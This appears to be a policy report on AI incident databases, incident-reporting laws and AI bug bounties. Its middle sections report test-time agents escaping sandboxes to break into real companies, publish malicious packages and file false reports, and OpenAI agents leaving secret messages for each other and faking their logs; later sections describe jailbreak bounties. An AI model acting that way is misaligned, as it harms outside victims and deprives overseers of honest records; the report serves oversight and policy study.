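| AI Incident Database | Human editors, from submissions | Near misses | Entry numbers up to 1,828 in November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Language models, from a news feed | Hazards, including general warnings | About 19,565 in December 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Its own team, with public submissions | Potential harms and controversies | Over 1,000, an old figure |

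The OECD's list is more than ten times as long as the AI Incident Database, but it does not necessarily cover more incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched both for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, six of them individual cases. The OECD system adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit or a long feature that appears months later can easily be counted as a new incident.

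It is also hard to look up how many incidents involve a given kind of harm. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, some based on technical causes and others on harms, because reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that none of these schemes covers the whole database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes an attempt to fill this gap by classifying incidents with language models, and a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers.

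### What has to happen before an incident gets in

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone must notice the harm, realise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. That record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If half of the incidents reaching each filter passed it, 1 in 64 would get through all six.

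The share of AI incidents that public databases record is unknown and varies widely from one kind of incident to another. If an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that goes viral and its maker apologises, the databases will almost certainly include it. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

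The number of incidents a database records depends heavily on whether anyone looks for them. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, yet at least 15 of the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026 concern it. In the *AI Incident Roundup* by Atherton (2026), the database's lead editor explains that reports of manipulated election videos prompted a search of past local press coverage, which turned up incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A similar search in another small country might well find as many incidents.

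### Why a rising count need not mean more dangerous AI

Journalists often report the totals as a trend. In TIME, Booth (2026) wrote that reports of AI incidents had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, citing the AI Incident Database. The number of entries depends on three things:

entries = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

In this invented example, all three change at once.

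| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 5 |
| Actual harms | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Share that reaches the database | 1% | 2% |
| Entries | 100 | 300 |

The number of entries triples, although actual harms rise by only half and each use becomes half as dangerous.

The OECD notes on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This partly corrects for growing press interest in AI, but the number of news stories is a poor substitute for the amount AI is used. Extra stories about product launches and stock prices would lower the share even if people were no safer.

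Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw counts and propose a remedy for each.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Analysts define and group incidents differently | Ask a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count, and over what period |
| More dangerous AI looks the same as more widely used AI | Estimate harm and exposure separately |
| Missing data looks like an absence of harm | Grade the evidence, fill gaps with indirect measures or expert estimates, and decline to answer if these are too weak |
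| Totals depend on how much people report | Compare two periods instead of relying on either total |

The last remedy works when the share of harms that reaches the database stays the same. If it had stayed at 1% in the example, entries would have risen from 100 to 150, matching the real increase in harm. Press attention to AI has varied a lot, so this is probably the weakest of the four remedies for databases built on news.

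The framework then sorts each harm by two trends: how many people or uses are exposed, and how much harm each exposure does. A harm is "escalating" if both are rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but each exposure does less harm, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but each exposure does more harm, and "receding" if both are falling.

Mengesha and colleagues applied this to chatbots and self-harm in the United States. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that rate to the estimated number of users of all chatbots, then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly. They estimated that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from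 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers classed the harm as "mitigating". When they allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, they gave "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "escalating" 10% and no clear answer 32%.

The totals are uncertain. OpenAI measured bad responses in conversations it had described as challenging, so the share across all conversations was probably lower, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently. The downward trend is more credible. Even if the 2024 total is a hundred times too high, chatbots failed in 24,000 conversations that year, and the AI Incident Database had two matching entries. Most of these conversations presumably did not end in injury or death, and the news mainly covers those that do.

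Nearly all of the estimate came from OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use, and almost none from either database. The researchers also could not classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not declare what they do and failed attempts go unreported. They also accept that the method will not identify new ways for AI to cause harm. A single well-described entry is more useful for that than any total, much as one convincing case report can alert a drug regulator.

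### Borrowing the phases of an epidemic

During an epidemic, health agencies must act on incomplete counts, so they often decide which phase an outbreak has reached instead of trying to measure it exactly. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose doing the same for AI, with six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has noticed one.
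2. Rare occurrence: isolated cases appear.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: cases grow faster than use of the technology.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: cases settle at a high level.
5. Endemic, mitigated: controls hold cases to a lower level.
6. Rare, mitigated: controls work and few cases remain.

A regulator might only monitor a harm in the second phase, but would investigate one in the third. A harm can also return to an earlier phase if a control stops working.

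To test whether news reports can reveal the phase, the researchers needed a harm with a reliable count. They chose self-driving car collisions because California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. They compared these reports with entries on self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

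The two records had almost nothing in common. The database gained at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. Their correlation was 0.12, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and allowing for late news reports raised it only to 0.20. The researchers then applied the same rules to both records to assign a phase to each month. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

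κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.06

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Based on the database, more than half the months fell into the first phase, "no evidenced occurrence", but companies had reported at least one collision to the state in each of those months.

Some of the mismatch arises because the state counts minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, and the database includes some accidents outside California. Even so, a regulator relying only on the news would have badly misjudged the pattern of collisions.

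Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. When they read the entries, they picked out Waymo's arrival on California's roads in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Their reading was sensible, but it is weak evidence for using expert panels, because the researchers did the reading themselves and also had the official data. The events they found were also changes in how many cars were on the road, and none showed the cars becoming safer or more dangerous.

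They also tried the method on 296 deepfake incidents, for which no official count exists. They estimated exposure from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and used Google searches to adjust for public attention. The adjusted figures jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for 43 months. But bookmarks are a poor measure of how often fraudsters use a tool, and the researchers found the jump in hindsight. Under their rules, the latest period was "endemic, mitigated". They overrode this with "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any outside measure had reduced deepfakes.

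### Estimating what the databases miss

Researchers can use the overlap between two databases to estimate how many incidents are in neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then see how many of the animals in a second catch are marked. Epidemiologists have adapted the method to correct disease counts.

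Suppose that one database holds 200 incidents of some kind, another holds 150, and 30 appear in both. The second database has caught 30 of the first one's 200, or 15%. If it has also caught 15% of all incidents, its 150 entries imply a total of 1,000:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the databases and m is the number of incidents they share. Together they hold 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different incidents, so 680 of the estimated 1,000 are in neither. Because the overlap is so small, chance alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 700 to 1,250.

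The calculation assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. This is clearly false when both databases depend on the news. Suppose there were 10,000 incidents, newspapers covered 1,000 of them, and the databases independently picked up 20% and 15% of those 1,000. The databases would again hold 200 and 150 incidents and share 30, so the formula would again give 1,000, which leaves out the 9,000 incidents that newspapers didn't cover.

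Even the estimate of incidents reported in the news would probably be too low. Both databases are more likely to pick up a famous case than one mentioned briefly in a local paper, which increases their overlap. If they shared 60 incidents instead of 30, the estimate would fall to 500.

Missed matches, by contrast, make the estimate too high. A researcher who recognised only 20 of the 30 shared incidents would estimate 1,500, and the OECD's duplicate entries make such errors likely. An editor who looks for incidents others have missed, as Atherton did in Kosovo, also raises the estimate by reducing the overlap. But Mengesha and colleagues think the two main databases draw on substantially the same sources, which would increase the overlap, so an estimate from well-matched entries is best treated as a minimum. Comparing one of the databases with a list that does not rely on journalists, such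 as hospital records or collision reports, would give a better estimate.

### How late entries arrive, and what they change

Abraham and colleagues measured the delay between an incident and its report. For self-driving cars, the mean delay was 170 days, but the curve they fitted to these delays has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for most of the mean. For deepfakes after 2021, the median delay was one day.

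The deepfake figure may understate the true delay. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the event if they can find it, then the date the harm began, and as a last resort the date the source was published. There may be no record of when a fraudster made a fake video, and an incident dated by its first news report will appear to have had no delay.

An incident then has to get from the news into the database. At least 17 of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 were about events more than a year old. One was a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, after police allegedly relied on a facial recognition match. Another was a suicide attempt in March 2025 by a Californian whose delusions GPT-4o had allegedly reinforced.

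Most of the delay in recording an incident can come before any news report. In mid-November 2026, the newest entries in the AI Incident Database included a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. The ring began work in 2022, prosecutors indicted 57 people in September 2026, and the case appeared in the database about ten weeks later. The OECD's daily search could have shortened only those ten weeks, not the roughly four years before the indictment.

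There is little evidence so far that an entry in one of these databases has changed a product or a rule. The AI Incident Database records responses, but usually to the incident itself rather than to the database entry. When a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026, the city suspended the service that day, before the database had an entry.

Abraham and colleagues trace one case in which an incident database influenced a newspaper's coverage. In the *AI Incident Roundup* of February 2026, Atherton wrote that "deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The study in the headline was a blog post about 108 new database entries, which could not show how common such fraud was.

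There is demand for better data on AI incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, 95% said they would use other people's estimates of trends in harm if the methods were sound. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposes a compulsory register under federal oversight, with first-hand reports that officials could investigate, and a channel for engineers and whistleblowers to report failures anonymously. Either would add incidents that journalists had not heard about.

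## When must an AI company report an incident to a government?

A legal duty to report can bring an incident to a government's attention without press coverage, but only if the company knows about the incident and the law covers it. As of December 2026, developers of the most powerful models have such a duty in the European Union and California, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. The American laws set a very high threshold for reporting. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold.

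### What each law requires

The table compares the EU's AI Act with California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It also covers the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to show companies how they can comply with the AI Act.

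| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; the Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Same as California |
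| What counts | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of fundamental rights | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same as California |
| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
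| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What becomes public | No routine publication | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

The two states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four events:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
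2. A "catastrophic risk" comes to pass and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Only the fourth event on the list can happen without harming anyone, so the laws don't require companies to report most near misses.

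An earlier version of New York's bill had a broader definition, covering incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. A spokesperson for the bill's author told the publication that these could include events that had not yet led to harm. The governor signed the final version, with California's narrower definition, on 27 March 2026, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

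The EU's code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For now, the EU duty that matters most is the one for general-purpose models.

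Both states also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Developers' reports are exempt from public records requests. California's first yearly summary, due on 1 January 2027 according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, may contain little information.

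All these deadlines run from the time the company learns of an incident. They limit how long it can take to tell the authorities, which is one part of the disclosure delay. They don't directly shorten the detection delay, and a company can meet every deadline without telling the public or the victims.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident happened during OpenAI's own testing, not through a customer's use. It is still the best available test of the reporting laws, because it caused real harm and several authorities had to decide whether the law covered it.

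*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article on the news site Mission Local (Pho, 2026), reports that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) exploited a software flaw to reach the internet during an internal test between June and July 2026. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated and found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs.

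OpenAI told the public about the break-in on 21 July and published a detailed report on 26 August. A legal commentary in Chinese, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), says outside safety experts found that OpenAI's staff had seen unusual communications in tests in May but let training continue. Hugging Face probably noticed the break-in itself, because when Anthropic later found similar break-ins by its own models, it said that one difference from OpenAI's case was that the victims had noticed nothing.

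OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. By late August the office had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, and in November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

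California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The wording of SB 53 suggests why. The first three categories of reportable incident don't apply, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth comes much closer to applying, because agents that fake their own logs are deceiving whoever monitors them. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and officials can reasonably disagree about whether a break-in at one company does. Because the law leaves such cases in doubt, it is a poor way for the government to learn about loss of control.

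Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill. OpenAI had opposed both bills, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The state's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI under a different power (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026).

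Lawyers also disagree about the EU's law. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the break-in but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Fischer and Presta are less sure that OpenAI had to report the break-in, which caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and arguably did no serious harm to property or fundamental rights. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

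The disagreement extends to unreleased models. Huxiu's commentary points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If that exclusion covers internal testing, the reporting duty may not apply to the models that companies understand least. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it from the Act. OpenAI's notice to the AI Office did not settle the question, because a company can report an incident without accepting that it was required to.

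### What a search of old records found

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review. On 23 July the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

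In each case, Anthropic had told Claude to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network and said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within about an hour. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real.

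Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two it had reached by then had detected the break-in. The earliest incident therefore went undetected for about three months. Anthropic notified the victims three days after it recognised what had happened, so even New York's 72-hour deadline would have saved almost no time.

The three incidents involved six test runs, about 1 in every 23,500 runs. If Anthropic had checked 1,000 runs at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six. It found them because it had kept the records, knew what to look for after OpenAI's announcement, and searched every run that might have reached the internet.

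Later cases had different delays. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Another Anthropic model, meant to complete a practice form, filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. The department processed none of them.

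Other companies took longer to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for waiting until it had finished its own investigation. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. A deadline could have helped in the Australian case, but only if the law had covered the breach. None of the laws in the table would have required Google to tell the public.

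### Washington's reporting process

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by AI. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes existing rules that cover some of the consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone outside the company.

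In October 2026 the federal government began to build a reporting process. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to alert federal officials. The day after that meeting, three federal agencies that deal with technical standards and cybersecurity published voluntary guidance on incidents in training and testing.

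The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. No outsider has to suffer harm, so the Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly qualify. The guidance also covers near misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and sets up channels for sharing both with the three agencies. Under the guidance, companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

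This definition is much better suited than California's to learning from failures, but neither the guidance nor the task force's demand for immediate disclosure is legally binding. The process therefore depends on companies' willingness to cooperate, at least until Congress passes a law.

### Would a dangerous use invented by a customer count?

The incidents of summer 2026 mostly involved models acting without instructions, but users can also invent dangerous uses that a model carries out as asked. The table applies the definitions to four hypothetical cases. Regulators may interpret the definitions differently.

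| What a customer does | EU | California and New York | Federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a chatbot during a crisis, and its answers contribute to suicide | Probably reportable | No | No |
| Uses a model to write messages that defraud people of $10 million | Possibly, as serious harm to property | No | No |
| Gets expert-level help from a model with a biological attack that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | No |
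| Plans the same attack, but the police stop it before anyone is hurt | Probably not | No | No |

The EU's law is the broadest because it covers even a single death and includes harm that a system causes indirectly. But a developer will report a death only after it learns of the death and accepts that its model played a part. A bereaved family may know about the conversations with the model months before the developer does.

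The state laws don't require the developer to report the first case, because it has not lost control of the chatbot and only one person has died. It would not have to report even a hundred such cases, because the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to a single incident. This is a serious weakness in a system for finding new dangers, because it excludes nearly all the separate cases that could together reveal one.

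The federal guidance leaves out all four cases for a different reason. It covers agents that do things nobody asked for and excludes incidents caused mainly by an attacker's instructions. The task force's broader remit includes jailbreaks, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards, so its process may eventually cover some deliberate misuse.

### GovAI's proposals and Stanford's case

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to policymakers in the EU and in US states. Events in 2026 show why each might matter.

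| Recommendation | Why it might matter |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | California's law requires actual harm in three of its four categories |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's law applies to unreleased models |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by choice, and its limited scope left questions open |
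| Make it easier to trace an agent to its source | A victim may detect a break-in without knowing whose agent was responsible |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic could search old tests only because it had kept the records |
| Try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly | A frank report can become evidence against the company that wrote it |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | The EU does not require companies to share lessons routinely across the industry |

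Under a voluntary agreement, developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI exchange information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear exactly how the agreement is implemented and used.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Stanford University researchers Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for reporting, based on the experience of medicine and transport. They argue that reports would give regulators some of the information that companies now keep to themselves. Regulators could then see which harms existing laws already cover and ask for new powers only where they need them. Stanford HAI expects that a reporting system can start small and grow in stages, without a new agency or massive new spending.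 Licensing and audits need more staff and money from the start.

Gailmard and colleagues would make reporting compulsory only for a narrow set of severe events, at least at first, and leave less serious harms to voluntary reports. GovAI wants compulsory reporting of near misses as well. The two positions can overlap, because a narrow set of severe events can include near misses. For example, a state could require a report whenever an AI agent gets into an outside system without permission, regardless of the damage, and leave milder problems to voluntary reports. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in without any argument about catastrophic risk.

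### Too many reports, too much liability, too little searching

A broader duty could produce more reports than officials can use. Gailmard and colleagues warn that vague or sweeping rules may discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm the system with poor data. AI testing makes the overload worse, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour thousands of times. If every successful attempt counted as a near miss, the companies that test most would look the most dangerous.

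But the workload looks manageable if only a few large developers have to report. If they sent in 10,000 reports a year and each took two hours to assess, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 full-time staff. That would be worthwhile even if only ten of the reports revealed a new danger. The objection is much stronger against a duty on every business that uses AI, which could bring in millions of reports.

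Liability is harder to deal with. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to prove. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible. The danger of prosecution seems limited for now. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, and it is unclear who is responsible when an AI system acts by itself. But Merken and Scarcella say prosecutors could argue that a company acted recklessly, and a company also has to consider civil lawsuits.

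A safe harbour would reduce this fear by protecting companies from some of the legal consequences of reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes one for liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

The main risk is that a safe harbour could protect a company from lawsuits by the people it has harmed. Lawmakers could limit this by barring only the report from use in court, so that victims could still sue and prove the incident with other evidence. Another option is to send reports to an agency that can't punish the company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, compares systems run by regulators with those run by other government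 agencies. A company may well be more candid with an agency that isn't its regulator, but that agency would have to pass serious cases to someone with the power to act.

Neither change would give a company enough reason to look for incidents. The deadline starts only when the company discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its records has nothing to report. New York's law narrows this gap slightly, because its 72-hour deadline also starts once the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion, but it can still avoid learning those facts.

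The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. An honest report could easily cost more than the fine if it led to lawsuits or a delayed launch.

A duty to search would address this problem more directly than larger fines for late reports. Lawmakers could require large developers to search their test records regularly and report how many they searched, what they looked for and what they found, even if they found nothing. Regulators could then compare the number of incidents found with the number of records searched. Anthropic's six bad runs are informative mainly because the company also disclosed that it had searched 141,006 runs.

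## What do bug bounties find?

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to people who find a flaw in a product and report it privately. Software companies have used bounties for years, and AI companies now offer up to $50,000 for a way around the safeguards on their models. Bounties have found flaws that would allow dangerous uses. They seldom reveal that someone is already using a model dangerously, because companies pay people for demonstrating flaws and rarely for reporting misuse they have seen.

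### How a software bounty works

A company first publishes the scope of its bounty: the products outsiders may test, the kinds of flaw it will pay for and the tests it forbids. A researcher who finds a flaw sends the company a private report with the steps to reproduce it. Staff then triage the report, checking that the flaw is real and has not already been reported, and estimating how much damage it could do. The company pays according to severity and fixes the flaw. The researcher or the company may later publish an account so that others can look for the same mistake.

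Large programmes attract many reports. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Google paid $10 million in bounties in 2023, and that outsiders had found more than 50,000 vulnerabilities in US Defense Department systems by March 2024.

Many other reports are worthless, and AI has made them easier to write. On 1 October 2026, Google announced that it would stop taking reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty until 2027. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google had already warned in March about AI-generated reports of bugs that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

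Automated reports add to the work of triage, which is checking whether each report is valid. Suppose a company receives 500 reports, 100 of them valid, and each takes an hour to check. That is five hours of checking per real flaw. If automated tools raise the total to 5,000 reports without adding any real flaws, it becomes 50 hours. But these tools also find real flaws that people had missed for years, so a company that refuses all automated reports will lose some good ones. Google kept its other bounties open, including the one for its AI products.

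Repairs can be slow too, so people who report flaws often put pressure on companies by setting a date after which they will publish. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws that Anthropic reports to others, and to 45 for the rest, starting in 2027. According to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026), Anthropic is making the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw in the meantime.

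There is some evidence that publicity gets flaws fixed faster. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, cite older research in which disclosure by outsiders greatly accelerated companies' repairs. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports a recent case that fits this pattern. The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software that connects AI agents to other systems. By late November 2026, developers had released fixes for the five flaws it had identified publicly, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. This case is weak evidence on its own, because researchers often wait for a fix before publishing.

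### Paying people to break AI safeguards

Most AI safety bounties concern jailbreaks. Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions. Anthropic expects someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a biological or chemical weapon, so a jailbreak that yields one answer is much less useful.

| Programme | Who could take part | Top reward | Published result |
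|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from August 2024 | Invited testers | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | Anyone | $20,000 | Four teams passed all eight levels |
| Anthropic, from May 2025 | Invited testers | $25,000, then $26,000 | A small number of potentially effective jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's safety bounty, from March 2026 | Open to applicants | Not announced | None at launch |
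| OpenAI's biology bounty, ongoing since July 2026 | Approved applicants | $50,000 | None at launch |
| Anthropic's bounty-platform programme for Fable 5, 2026 | Security researchers | Not announced | None at launch |

In August 2024 Anthropic invited testers to attack a safety system it had not yet released. To succeed, a tester had to get detailed answers to all ten of the forbidden questions provided. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that none of the 183 active participants succeeded, though together they spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months.

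By the rule of three, that result was still consistent with a success rate of up to 3/183, or about 1.6%. The next test, a public challenge, ran for eight days. HackerOne, which hosted it, reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak. The two tests used different systems and questions, so their success rates aren't strictly comparable, but the public challenge found the kind of failure that the first test had missed.

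Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the 339 as people who had already got past the first question. If so, more people tried and the true success rate was lower. The successful testers took about 50 hours on average, and none took less than about 33. The answers they obtained usually lacked detail that an unguarded model would have given. Anthropic ran the challenge on earlier versions of its classifiers and warns that the versions it later deployed might be easier or harder to beat.

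Anthropic calculates that a winner who works 50 hours for its later top reward of $26,000 earns $520 an hour. The public challenge's $55,000 would have come to about $160 each if split among all 339 participants. This testing is cheap for the company, but a skilled tester may find other buyers. Anthropic acknowledges that its bounty could fail if universal jailbreaks are worth more elsewhere, and it pays outside firms to watch black markets for them.

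Once Anthropic knows of a jailbreak, it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, although fixing a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months. In one experiment, retraining on earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. But the retraining also raised the share of harmless questions wrongly blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% in one set of advanced biology questions.

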